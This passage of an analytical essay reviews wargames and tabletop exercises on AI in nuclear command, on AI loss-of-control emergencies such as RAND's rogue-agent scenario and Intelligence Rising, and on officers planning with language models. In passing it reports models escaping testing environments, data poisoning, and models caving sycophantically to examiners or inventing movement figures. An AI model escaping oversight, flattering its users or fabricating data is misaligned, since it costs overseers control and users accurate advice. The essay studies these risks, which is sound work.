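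Later, some uninformed players objected to attacking Purple State's communications, because its software would then work from old data and give its leaders even worse advice. Informed players discussed slowing the crisis by confusing the systems that advised Purple State's leaders, but were reluctant to hit data-processing centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. CSIS's account is inconsistent on this point, because another passage lists data processing among the informed group's preferred targets.

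One good conversation can show that experts have such worries, and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, organised its exercise mainly to produce such conversations. Testing whether knowing about a rival's AI makes these worries more common would require a bigger experiment.

### A tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of an attack, connect leaders with each other and carry launch orders. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a project on adding AI to these systems. The US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the project, which included roundtable discussions, two workshops and a tabletop exercise called BOUNDAR(ies).

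The project's participants included senior people from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office, and AI researchers, particularly from AI safety. They spoke on condition of anonymity. In the exercise, they played national security advisers to a head of government during a crisis between four fictional countries.

Each round gave AI a bigger role. The players first decided whether to add AI to their nuclear systems, and then how to respond when an adversary matched or outdid them. Next, AI combined data from several sources into one stream, which a decision-support algorithm used. The players then faced attacks on the decision-support system, and finally AI that helped choose targets.

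Players discounted the AI tools' output and had more confidence in human sources, though Wehsener and colleagues do not estimate how much more. Some players pointed out that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human source but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others suspected that people overestimate the accuracy of intelligence from human sources.

The exercise can't show that the players relied too little on AI. They complained that they lacked comprehensive accuracy statistics for these systems, so nobody could say whether the advice was good enough to use. They also feared data poisoning, in which an adversary plants false information for an AI to learn from. It is reasonable to distrust an untested system that an enemy may have tampered with when the decision could start a nuclear war.

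The players' caution also depended on what the AI did. They had few objections to CasX, an algorithm for reducing casualties, but DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation, was far more controversial. Although a mistake by CasX could kill many people, one by DialY could convince a government that an attack was safe when it would start a nuclear exchange.

Many players were willing to leave AI systems on during the crisis to measure their accuracy, though some of these players were not comfortable using the systems. Running them only as a test is a sensible way to collect data, but it may be hard to sustain. An adviser can't forget an AI warning after seeing it, and a leader who ignores a warning that turns out to be right will have to explain why.

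A technical expert suggested a more workable distinction, between using an algorithm only to generate hypotheses and using the same algorithm to verify them. People treat its warning of an attack as an idea to check in the first case and as confirmation in the second. The technical participants generally thought the first use easier to defend, but it requires enough time to check the warning, and people may have only a few minutes to decide about an incoming missile.

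The exercise also showed that AI researchers and policymakers understood "explainability" differently. AI researchers use the word for technical methods that make a model's results easier to understand, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. A minister could therefore approve an "explainable" system and find out in a crisis that nobody present can explain its warning. The researchers also questioned whether the fictional systems were realistic. The policymakers could not judge this and distrusted the systems regardless.

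Wehsener and colleagues conclude that a formal arms control treaty on AI in nuclear systems faces considerable obstacles, partly because governments do not yet know how much the technology will help or endanger them. They instead propose smaller confidence-building measures, including declared limits on military AI, shared safety standards, training for policymakers and better crisis hotlines.

These proposals may be good, but the exercise did not test any of them. Wehsener and colleagues also say that the exercise and the other discussions "validated" established risks, such as countries racing to adopt AI before it is safe. That claim is too strong. The organisers wrote a round about an adversary outcompeting the players, and many players work on these risks for a living, so it is not surprising that they raised them.

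### Why a discussion and an experiment give different evidence

Rautenbach calls the institute's project a structured tabletop exercise, not specifically experimental wargaming. Its strength is that participants could question the premises and propose responses that the designers did not have to think of beforehand. Players in the CSIS games could choose only from 24 options. In the institute's exercise, players proposed telling the adversary that their AI was still in development, and moving money from AI research to conventional forces and missiles.

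However, the mix of people matters a lot in a discussion. Wehsener and colleagues write that the results would probably have been very different without the AI researchers, who knew what to ask. They also attribute views to "some participants" without giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether a view was common or came from two people who argued it well.

The CSIS games assigned players to groups at random, which makes it less likely that one group was more hawkish from the start. Everyone faced the same attacks, so the organisers could compare their answers directly. With enough players, this design could show how much a better intelligence estimate changes decisions. A discussion can't show this however many people take part, because they all hear the same information and arguments. The CSIS games had the controls of an experimental wargame but were not repeated many times.

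The two methods would work well in sequence. The institute's players noted that people might trust human and machine sources differently. An experiment could then test this by giving many groups the same warning, telling half that it came from an analyst and half that it came from an algorithm with the same track record.

Both studies are better evidence of leaders' beliefs about AI than of how they handle its advice. The CSIS players had opinions about a rival's AI but no AI adviser of their own. The institute's players considered AI advice, but the published findings don't compare their decisions with a known right answer. Neither study gives a rate of overreliance or underreliance. Measuring those rates requires an experiment that includes wrong advice, such as a false warning of a nuclear attack from a faulty AI adviser.

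### Later exercises, in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology brought together more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society groups for a one-day exercise. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) contains the exercise's scenarios and questions. Groups discussed four possible worlds in 2030. In the first, nuclear powers use a lot of AI under agreed rules, and in the second they race to adopt it without rules. In the third they keep AI out of critical functions, and in the fourth only some of them show restraint.

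The participants had to explain how each world might come about and what its risks and opportunities were, but they did not have to make decisions in a crisis. In response to one question, they gave opinions on the risks of relying too much on AI-generated intelligence, but the exercise did not observe whether they would do so. In three of the four scenarios, AI errors had already caused near misses, so a participant who concluded that AI was dangerous might partly have been repeating the briefing.

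The European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European leaders that works on security, came closer to a game with human players. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop that used an early prototype of a "digital twin", here a computer simulation of a nuclear crisis. The players included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers from Europe, North America and Australia.

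Each group played the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technologies, so players relied on intelligence updates, diplomacy and their own discussion. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks. The third kept these and added automated warnings that pointed out where bias might affect a decision, without recommending what to do.

Pogrebna and Paul report that groups welcomed the AI's output when it matched their expectations ("It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said) and tended to set it aside when it didn't. Few groups reported asking what assumptions were built into the model or how they would notice an error. If this is typical, whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion depends partly on whether the output matches what they already think.

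Part of this behaviour is reasonable. Suppose a group is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 80%, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time ($0.56/0.62$), so the group should feel more confident. When they disagree, the AI is right about 63% of the time ($0.24/0.38$), so the group should be less sure of the AI but still usually follow it. Selective trust becomes a mistake when the group dismisses the AI simply for disagreeing.

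The workshop can't show how often this happened. Its summary says that trust "was shown" to be selective, but most of the evidence is participants' reflections, often about how real leaders might behave. The organisers had also asked them to look for bias, which made them more likely to report it.

By the third round, every group had already played the crisis twice, so better decisions could have come from the bias warnings or from practice. The organisers could separate the two effects by having some groups play the third round without the warnings.

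Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) covers a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which the players in a nuclear wargame were AI models instead of people.

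## Exercises in which leaders respond to an AI emergency

In some exercises, the AI itself is the emergency. In many of these scenarios, people have lost control of an AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. In other scenarios, countries and companies race to build the most advanced AI.

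The two series with detailed public records are the "Day After" exercises of RAND, an American research organisation, and a game called Intelligence Rising. In both, players make AI policy without an AI adviser. Their choices can show how people might govern AI under pressure, as long as a reader can separate those choices from what the organisers wrote into the game.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

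RAND's exercises are about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but AGI is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND ran one scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a cabinet-level group that advises the President. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation, so RAND could repeat the exercise with different audiences. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, while the third run had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior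 ones.

In the opening briefing, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies reported similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to recommend a response and ways to prevent another attack.

The second turn took place a week later. An expert told the players that uncontrolled AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were behind the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their motives. The players had to recommend new actions and review their earlier ones.

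In the first turn, all four groups debated who was responsible. Players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to respond assertively and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw that they could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so they also looked for steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

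In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to understand the agents' motives and find a way to communicate with them. Two groups discussed the public's role but couldn't agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

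Smith and colleagues report that players wanted faster ways to analyse AI and attribute attacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

The players never had to judge anything an AI told them. The agents stayed silent, and the players learned about them from human briefers and a fictional intelligence assessment. However, at least some players in every run wanted AI-enabled defences against future attacks. A government that followed this advice after losing control of one AI would have to decide whether to believe another AI's reports about it. Adding that decision to the scenario would test how far players rely on AI.

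### What RAND wrote and what the players added

A wargame's conclusion is weaker evidence if the players were unlikely to contradict it. RAND withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and revealed it in the second, so the security officials who played were almost certain to find attribution of the attack on Los Angeles important. Their reasons and disagreements were less predictable.

| Conclusion | What the scenario already contained | What the players added |
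|---|---|---|
| The government must attribute AI attacks quickly | An unknown attacker, identified a week later | The responses to different culprits conflict, but some steps make sense for all of them |
| It needs a way to shut down selected systems | An attack through connected machines, with a shutdown already under consideration | Doubts that a wide shutdown was feasible, and worries about security and civil rights |
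| It needs a back channel to China | AI agents spreading worldwide | All four groups wanted to cooperate with China despite suspecting it earlier |
| It needs secure communications | AI agents throughout the world's digital systems | Only one group pointed out that its own plans relied on networks the AI had probably compromised |
| It needs a plan for addressing the public | Deaths and widespread disruption | Two groups discussed this and disagreed about what civilians should do |

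The row on secure communications may be the most useful. All four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one noticed that the AI had probably compromised the phones and networks they would use. RAND had not planned this as a test, and the players could easily have done better or worse. The result suggests that intelligent people can accept a premise about a rogue AI and then forget it when they make plans.

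RAND gave the players no information in the first turn about who was responsible, so their debate shows whom they already suspected, not how well they judged evidence. The second turn went ahead as written whatever they had recommended, like the accident in the Stanford game. A group that had mobilised against China therefore never found out whether China would still cooperate a week later.

The method of recording also affects the results. RAND's notetakers looked for key issues, missing capabilities and "playbooks", meaning plans for a particular kind of crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories for a different crisis and also ends with capabilities and playbooks that the government could develop. Organisers who ask what is missing will get a list of gaps, which may well be correct. But the length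 of that list is weak evidence of how unprepared a country is, particularly without a matching list of what players thought was already good enough.

Running more games doesn't solve this problem. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* combines observations from 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. RAND says every game in the series presents a future in which advances in AGI outpace governance. If players in all 26 games agreed that governance was too slow, they would mostly be repeating what the scenario had told them.

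A more doubtful claim comes from RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games' scenario, China exploits Americans' grievances about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND, players concluded that the propaganda worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. The players may be right about the American public, but the targets existed only in the scenario, and people role-playing a policy meeting can't discover how a population responds to propaganda.

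### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, players have more freedom, and their choices change what happens next. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, and draw on them in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025).

Usually, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. A turn represents two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its AI research between projects on a "technology tree", which shows the earlier advances each project requires. Teams can keep their actions or research secret. The facilitator then decides the results of all the moves together, considering each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power, and often rolls dice. New AI products bring harms, such as misinformation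 or job losses, which the teams can try to reduce.

"Radically transformative AI" is at the top of the tree. The designers compare its effect on society to that of farming and the steam engine. A team that reaches it has to decide whether to deploy it, and a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

Few of the players were leaders. Student groups, university courses and other training programmes account for 19 of the 43 games, and AI companies for four. Five more took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism community, many of whose members already worry about AI risk.

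Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams often hacked each other to steal research and secretly broke commitments. Companies usually sided with their own country's government. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns at the same table, though nobody had told them to. When one side was about to win the race, the runner-up sometimes attacked it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players in company roles often spoke about the importance of safety, and that many knew the subject well. Yet no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some groups did pause development before anyone had a finished system, and the researchers say this frequently led to better outcomes.

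As in RAND's scenario, the teams have no AI adviser. They decide how much to spend on making AI safe and when to release it, but they don't have to judge whether an AI's account of itself is true.

### When the rules produce the result

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed their game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they report that companies outpaced governments in most games. Players could have prevented this, so the result mainly shows that people playing governments found it hard to keep up under these rules. The designers also made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts, to persuade players that such rapid progress was possible, though they say that real progress later came closer to the game's pace than they had expected.

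Other findings are almost restatements of the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that complete nationalisation of AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West. In the game, an American team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or the courts. The rule may be realistic, but in that case the evidence for the finding comes from American politics, not from the 43 games.

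The conclusion that good outcomes almost always require cooperation has a similar problem. Each team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. Suppose that every system has an 80% chance of being safe, a figure invented here for illustration. With $n$ teams deploying, the chance that all the systems are safe is

$$0.8^n$$

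which is 80% for one team, 64% for two and 51% for three. A race is therefore more dangerous in the game even if every team is equally careful. The real world might work this way too, but the games can't show that it does.

The same arithmetic makes the treaty results look less bleak. Few games had an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and in those that did, usually at least one party defected. This could happen even if most parties were honest most of the time. If each of four parties independently kept its word 80% of the time, 59% of agreements would still have at least one defector.

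No rule forced teams to deploy, so their refusal to delay is better evidence of how the players themselves make decisions. But the game still encouraged deployment. Teams had formal victory conditions and often reached radically transformative AI on the last turn, when delaying might mean giving up their chance of winning. The players would not have to live with the results of an accident, and after hours of play they may have wanted to see what happened. The head of a real company would face some of the same temptations but would have to live with the results. Organisers could measure how much knowing the last turn affects players' decisions by hiding which turn is last in half the games.

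Players also tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Most games took place in Europe or North America, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that many players felt more comfortable in Western roles. These portrayals are better evidence of how the players imagine the Chinese government than of what it would do.

All these patterns come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and write the article. They filled in forms after only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge that they pushed the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly, and that their impressions are not independent because they regularly compared notes. When they write "most games", they are estimating from experience.

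### Preparation instead of measurement

Organisers can reply that most of this criticism is irrelevant because they run the exercises to prepare people. RAND says on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page that its hundreds of simulations are meant to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and others. Rich Girven of RAND, describing 52 runs of nine scenarios, asks whether institutions can learn faster than the technologies they build. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed Intelligence Rising mainly for teaching.

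One run of an exercise can be enough to find a gap in preparedness, just as one fire drill can be enough to find a locked exit. If nobody in the room knows who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, the organisers don't need a control group or a significance test to establish that, and it doesn't matter that the emergency was invented.

This is a good reply when someone can check the gap afterwards. Lawyers can find out who may order a company to shut down its robots, and engineers can find out whether a waterworks can run without its computers. An exercise is useful if it leads them to check. RAND's Societal Warfare games identified one such gap, which is that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

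The reply works less well for claims about what would close a gap. The players had no fast way to attribute the attack, but testing whether a fast attribution tool would have improved their response requires comparing groups with and without one. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which players have such a tool or better-protected infrastructure. Randomly assigning the tool to some groups would make those runs an experiment. The tool should also be wrong sometimes, because a quick but false report that China was responsible could do more harm than no report.

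Preparation needs some standard of success too. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley reports advice from companies that work on cybersecurity exercises. One recommends setting success criteria in advance, such as response time and whether people alert the right colleagues. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, warns that groups without a clear plan end up playing "infosec [information security] Dungeons and Dragons." Such a standard needs no statistics. For RAND's scenario, it could be whether a group had named the official responsible for each recommended action by the end of the two hours.

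An exercise can also prepare people for the wrong emergency. Everyone who played Robot Insurgency learned that a rogue AI was responsible for the attack. In a real attack, some of them might suspect an AI too quickly and ask for help from the government that launched the attack. RAND could reduce this risk by changing the culprit between runs and giving players imperfect evidence of the culprit's identity.

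In its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two exercises with companies, federal agencies and international partners. In the first, participants worked through how they would share information during a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA says the two exercises helped it refine a playbook for responding jointly to AI security incidents. The next step would be to test whether people who have the playbook share the right information faster than people who don't.

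AI companies now hold exercises of their own. According to an Axios report that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through scenarios of a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, Tom's Hardware's article on the Axios report, connects the exercises with recent warnings and with incidents in which OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments.

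Axios says this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. That could help companies influence the laws that follow a disaster, but it isn't practice for stopping one. RAND's players expected the government to depend on AI companies for expertise during the attack, so officials and companies would probably learn more by rehearsing the response together.

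## Staff officers planning with a language model

Few players in the exercises so far had to base further work on an AI's advice. Officers at American military colleges, however, have planned campaigns with the help of a working language model. The errors in these games were the model's own, not scripted by the organisers.

A military staff plans in steps. In mission analysis, it works out what the task requires, what forces and supplies it has, and what stands in the way. It then develops several ways of doing the job, called courses of action, compares them, and recommends one to the commander. Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake can affect the whole plan.

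### The War College game of 18 July 2025

The clearest case comes from the US Army War College, which educates senior officers. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game about US Army Pacific, played during a course for officers who staff the Army's regional headquarters. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan. When they allowed it, still early in the game, the team immediately asked the system for solutions. Donovan's first recommendation did not account for the team's limited resources, but it looked sound, and the team built on it. About thirty minutes into play, the players realised that the plan would not work with what they had. Even then, one of them deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and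 Metcalf, the team was slow to adjust and nearly lost the game as a result.

The organisers had been cautious because of an earlier game. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that the War College had used Donovan in a weeklong secret-level game in late May. When users asked how long a unit needed to move, the system gave a plausible figure instead of calculating one. Its poor geographic reasoning made its movement tables even less reliable, and it lost track of earlier work unless users managed its memory. The programme that paid for the licences could not fund improvements, so Donovan was no better after the game.

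The organisers therefore had good reason to expect trouble with resource limits in July, since checking them is largely arithmetic. It is less clear whether the players knew about these weaknesses. If nobody had told them, they had more reason to take the first plan seriously, but not to defend it after finding the flaw.

Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", since they describe one team and quote one remark. The player may have been defending the plan, as they believe, or explaining how the team had missed the mistake. They also give no result for a team without Donovan. Human planners overlook resource limits too, and thirty minutes may not be a long time to find such a flaw. The episode shows that experienced officers can build on a bad machine-made plan, but not how often they do or whether they would have planned better without Donovan.

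### Anchoring and automation bias

Wilcox and Metcalf see both automation bias and anchoring in this game. Anchoring happens when the first proposal sets the range of ideas people consider afterward.

Suppose a model proposes moving three brigades to an island in five days, but there are only enough ships for one. A team with automation bias doesn't count the ships, because the software has produced a finished plan. An anchored team may count them and see the problem, but then spend an hour looking for more ships or stretching the schedule to eight days. It never asks whether one brigade and some air defences would be enough.

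A human proposal can anchor a team just as well, and a colonel's bad first draft might be harder to drop than a machine's. An experiment could separate the two biases by giving many teams the same flawed plan under four conditions:

| When the team sees the plan | Told that an AI wrote it | Told that an officer wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Before drafting its own | Anchoring and automation bias can both occur | Mainly anchoring |
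| After drafting its own | Mainly automation bias | Little of either |

The cause would be anchoring if teams kept more of the flaws when they saw the plan early, regardless of who they thought wrote it, and automation bias if they kept more when they thought an AI wrote it, regardless of when they saw it. The War College did not make these comparisons, and both could have been at work in July. Building on the plan looks like anchoring, while the remark about the machine looks like automation bias.

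Anchoring and automation bias need different treatment. A team can reduce anchoring by changing the order of its work, even if it trusts the software as much as before. Reducing automation bias requires changing how much people trust the software and what they check.

Language models may make anchoring worse because their first drafts look finished. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that the scarcest resource in a headquarters is now the willingness to say no. But a draft that took little effort should also be easier to throw away. A team could ask a model for five plans before discussing any of them, which would be too much to ask of a tired staff. This only helps if the plans really differ.

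### The exercise in which nobody raised Taiwan

In Wilcox and Metcalf's other example, an exercise on 1 July 2025, Army officers on a basic course for strategists had to propose a US policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack, with Donovan's help. At the end, the lead facilitator pointed out that the officers had not addressed Taiwan or the wider region. Taiwan was also missing from Donovan's output, the scenario and the students' papers.

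Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model failed at abductive reasoning, which they describe as making inferences about unprecedented problems. They think language models can only extend patterns in earlier data, and that no amount of prompting can change this.

That is a lot to conclude from one omission. The students also left out Taiwan, which doesn't show that army officers can't reason abductively. Taiwan is among the most discussed subjects in US–China relations, so an adviser could raise it from precedent alone. A simpler explanation is that the model used only the material it was given. Asking it which regional issues the draft had missed would have tested this.

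It is also doubtful that Donovan caused the omission, because the facilitator had noticed students leaving Taiwan out ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. That explanation doesn't involve AI. The omission is an omission error in the sense used here only if the students left Taiwan out because the system didn't prompt them, and a group without the system might have left it out too.

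The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, which counts against simple anchoring. The model may still have made their proposal more aggressive, but nobody knows what they would have proposed without it.

The exercise shows that an AI adviser is a poor safeguard against a group's blind spots if it sees only what the group has written. If it doesn't point out a gap, users may assume there is none.

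### Marine officers who mostly asked each other

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, the more noticeable problem was that students often did not use the AI. The college ran five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year and gave a small number of students a language model tool in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, describes the exercises using student surveys and the vendor's usage data.

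Students used the tool mostly at the beginning, especially in mission analysis. Chapa and Cantu connect this with divergent thinking, in which a group produces many ideas before it sorts them. Fewer students used it in the later steps, but those who did reported better answers. They may have learned to write better prompts with practice. Or the students who were getting poor answers may have given up by then, which would raise the average even if nobody improved.

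The students were also keener to use the tool outside their own specialties. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult it when an exercise gave him a role such as logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, the planning staffs were big enough for many students to work in their own fields. These students saw little need for the tool and often found its output redundant. But that exercise also had larger groups and came at the end of the year, so expertise may not be the only reason use fell.

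Inexperience was another obstacle. Many students started out enthusiastic but became frustrated as they struggled to get anything useful from the model. When a question came up, they turned to one another, because another student knew the scenario, could argue back and didn't need a well-written prompt.

These habits expose students to the risks seen in the War College game. A machine's first answer can anchor the group most strongly at the beginning of planning. An artillery officer working as a logistician would also struggle to notice that a plan needs more ships than exist. He may still be right to use the tool, because a fairly reliable adviser is more useful to someone who knows little. But someone who knows logistics should then check the result.

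### What usage data leave out

Usage logs and surveys measure how much people use a tool, not whether they were right to rely on it. The data therefore can't show that low use was a problem, though Chapa and Cantu treat it as one to solve.

If two officers each send the model 20 prompts, their logs look the same even when one copies the answers into the plan and the other reads them and rejects most. A third officer sensibly sends no prompts because she knows the subject better than the model does, but her log looks like underuse.

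Surveys have a different weakness, which is that a student who calls an answer "high quality" may mean that it was correct, or only that it was well written and matched what he already thought. Novices are especially likely to miss the difference.

To show that students relied too little on the tool, the college would have needed to know whether the tool's advice was right, whether the students used it in the plan, and what they would have written without it. A whole plan has no single correct answer, but organisers could score parts of it, such as fuel needs, movement times and the number of available ships, even if they disagreed about the strategy. Chapa and Cantu explain that the college judged success by whether students wrestled with a new tool, not by whether their plans were flawless. That is a sensible aim for a school, but meeting it would not show whether more use would have produced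 better plans.

### Results from 2026

A newer War College study tested models without a human team. For *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) had three faculty panels give the college's oral examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in February and March. The models spoke with the examiners and answered two or three questions from the official list, then impromptu ones. All four passed without having the course materials. Claude averaged an A and the others a B+.

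Only eight examiners took part, all volunteers who knew they were grading an AI. Still, the models' answers clearly showed knowledge of the material that the college tests. When they could choose a regional command to discuss, all four chose the Indo-Pacific, probably because so much has been published about it. If a similar model omitted Taiwan, a lack of relevant training data would therefore be a less likely explanation.

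In this examination, ChatGPT kept returning to the approach in its first answer, and one panel noticed that it held on to deterrence theory. If a model does this in planning, its five alternative plans may be variations of the same plan.

The faculty also noted that all the models gave way when challenged instead of defending their positions. Grok agreed at once when told that its answers were becoming too operational, and Claude replied, "Of course. You're right," when an examiner challenged it on a planning error. Giving way was the right response if the examiner was correct, so examiners would also have to challenge correct answers to learn whether the models were recognizing errors or merely complying.

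A compliant adviser is of little use for checking a plan. Suppose that 60% of a staff's draft plans are sound, and that a model approves 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones (all invented figures). The chance that an approved plan is sound is then

$$\frac{0.6\times0.95}{0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.80}\approx 0.64$$

which is hardly better than the 60% the staff started with. "The machine said it was okay" would be almost worthless as evidence, even though the machine had approved nearly every good plan. Asking it to list the three likeliest reasons for failure would probably be more useful than asking if the plan is okay, because the staff could then check each reason.

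The War College also planned a strategic-level game with the new Western Hemisphere Command for spring 2026. Wilcox and Pfaff say the game would set standards for evaluating these systems. Its results don't appear to be public.

Reports from elsewhere in the Army have been more favourable. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) concludes that AI is a powerful partner for speeding up mission analysis, based on an experiment at the Army Command and General Staff College that compared a normal staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents. The groups differed in size as well as in their use of AI, so a third group of two students without AI would make the result much easier to interpret. Students in a two-person team also have fewer colleagues to object to a bad draft, which is the kind of help the Marine students sought from each other.

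Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division reported in an article for the Modern War Institute that their staff used AI to produce three complete orders during a training rotation, each in about 23 hours. They think the real benefit was that this gave people more time to think. The rotation was field training, not a wargame, and the officers were describing their own work.

Col. Ryan Bell's brigade, which also trained with language models for a year, decided not to use them to develop courses of action. Bell told reporters that the models don't really understand three-dimensional space (Breaking Defense, 2026). His view fits what the War College found in May 2025 but conflicts with *Agentic Warfare*, a Scale AI policy paper that lists developing courses of action among the tasks the military should start with. Scale AI sells Donovan, so it has a financial interest in that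 recommendation. A commander who has watched a tool fail at a task has better grounds for ruling it out than a vendor has for recommending it, though the tool should be retested whenever the model changes.

### Where the two colleges' advice conflicts

Wilcox and Metcalf want people to think about a problem before they ask a model about it. This should reduce anchoring, but the July game suggests that a delay alone isn't enough. The organisers kept the team from using Donovan at first, but the team still adopted the model's first plan as soon as it could. A team probably needs to write down its own plan, or at least its resource limits, before it sees the model's plan.

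Even then, people can anchor on their own first draft and dismiss a better idea from the model. An officer working outside his specialty may have little to write, but he could still list the requirements any plan would have to meet, such as the number of ships and the deadline, and ask a specialist for whatever he doesn't know.

Their second proposal is to make models fail during planners' training, so that planners see the limits for themselves. There is some experimental evidence that seeing a model fail reduces overreliance. It might also make people reject good advice, so training should include tasks the model does well. Lessons about specific weaknesses will go out of date. An officer who learned in 2025 that the model can't calculate may be wrong about a later system that has a calculator, but the habit of checking its totals will remain useful.

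The Command and General Staff College has started to teach such habits. *More than a buzzword*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that students and faculty had two hours of instruction, including how to override an AI agent's output, before a one-day wargame with the agent. The agent let students play nine turns in a day, compared with about two in a dice-driven game. The college has since added a 48-hour elective on AI. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* reports that 130 students took it and that nearly two thirds had little or no experience using AI in operations.

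Breaking a model in a game is useful only if the game reveals the model's mistake. War Room describes another War College game, Pacific Strategy, in which students used a language model to help write their plans and the faculty used one to help adjudicate them. The faculty decided the outcomes of large battles and corrected the model's fabrications, but questions such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours kept coming up. If only a model had judged the plans, a plan with impossible movement times might have succeeded, and the students would have learned to trust the model.

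Chapa and Cantu recommend building AI into the group's work through training, peer coaching, prepared prompt templates, and fixed checkpoints at which a team must use AI output, such as initial mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and risk assessment. These measures would probably increase use of AI, but their effect on the plans would depend on the tool. Donovan's movement times, for example, were guesses, so requiring every staff to consult it about them would have put guesses into every plan.

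The two sets of advice overlap. Chapa and Cantu also want planners to compare their own analysis with the AI's recommendations, which assumes that they have done some. A checkpoint would satisfy both colleges if it came after the team had written its own answer, but not if it came at the very start of mission analysis, because the AI's answer could then become the team's starting point.

Wilcox and Metcalf disagree more deeply with Chapa and Cantu about what to do when the tool isn't helping. Wilcox and Metcalf say that users should stop immediately if AI begins to erode their understanding of the plan, and work without it until they have recovered that understanding. Under Chapa and Cantu's proposal, a team in that position might reach its next checkpoint and have to consult the AI again. The War College advice from Wilcox and Metcalf seems better here, because the officers will have to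 explain the plan to their commander and change it when something goes wrong. A checkpoint could instead require the team to *consider* using AI and record why it did or didn't.

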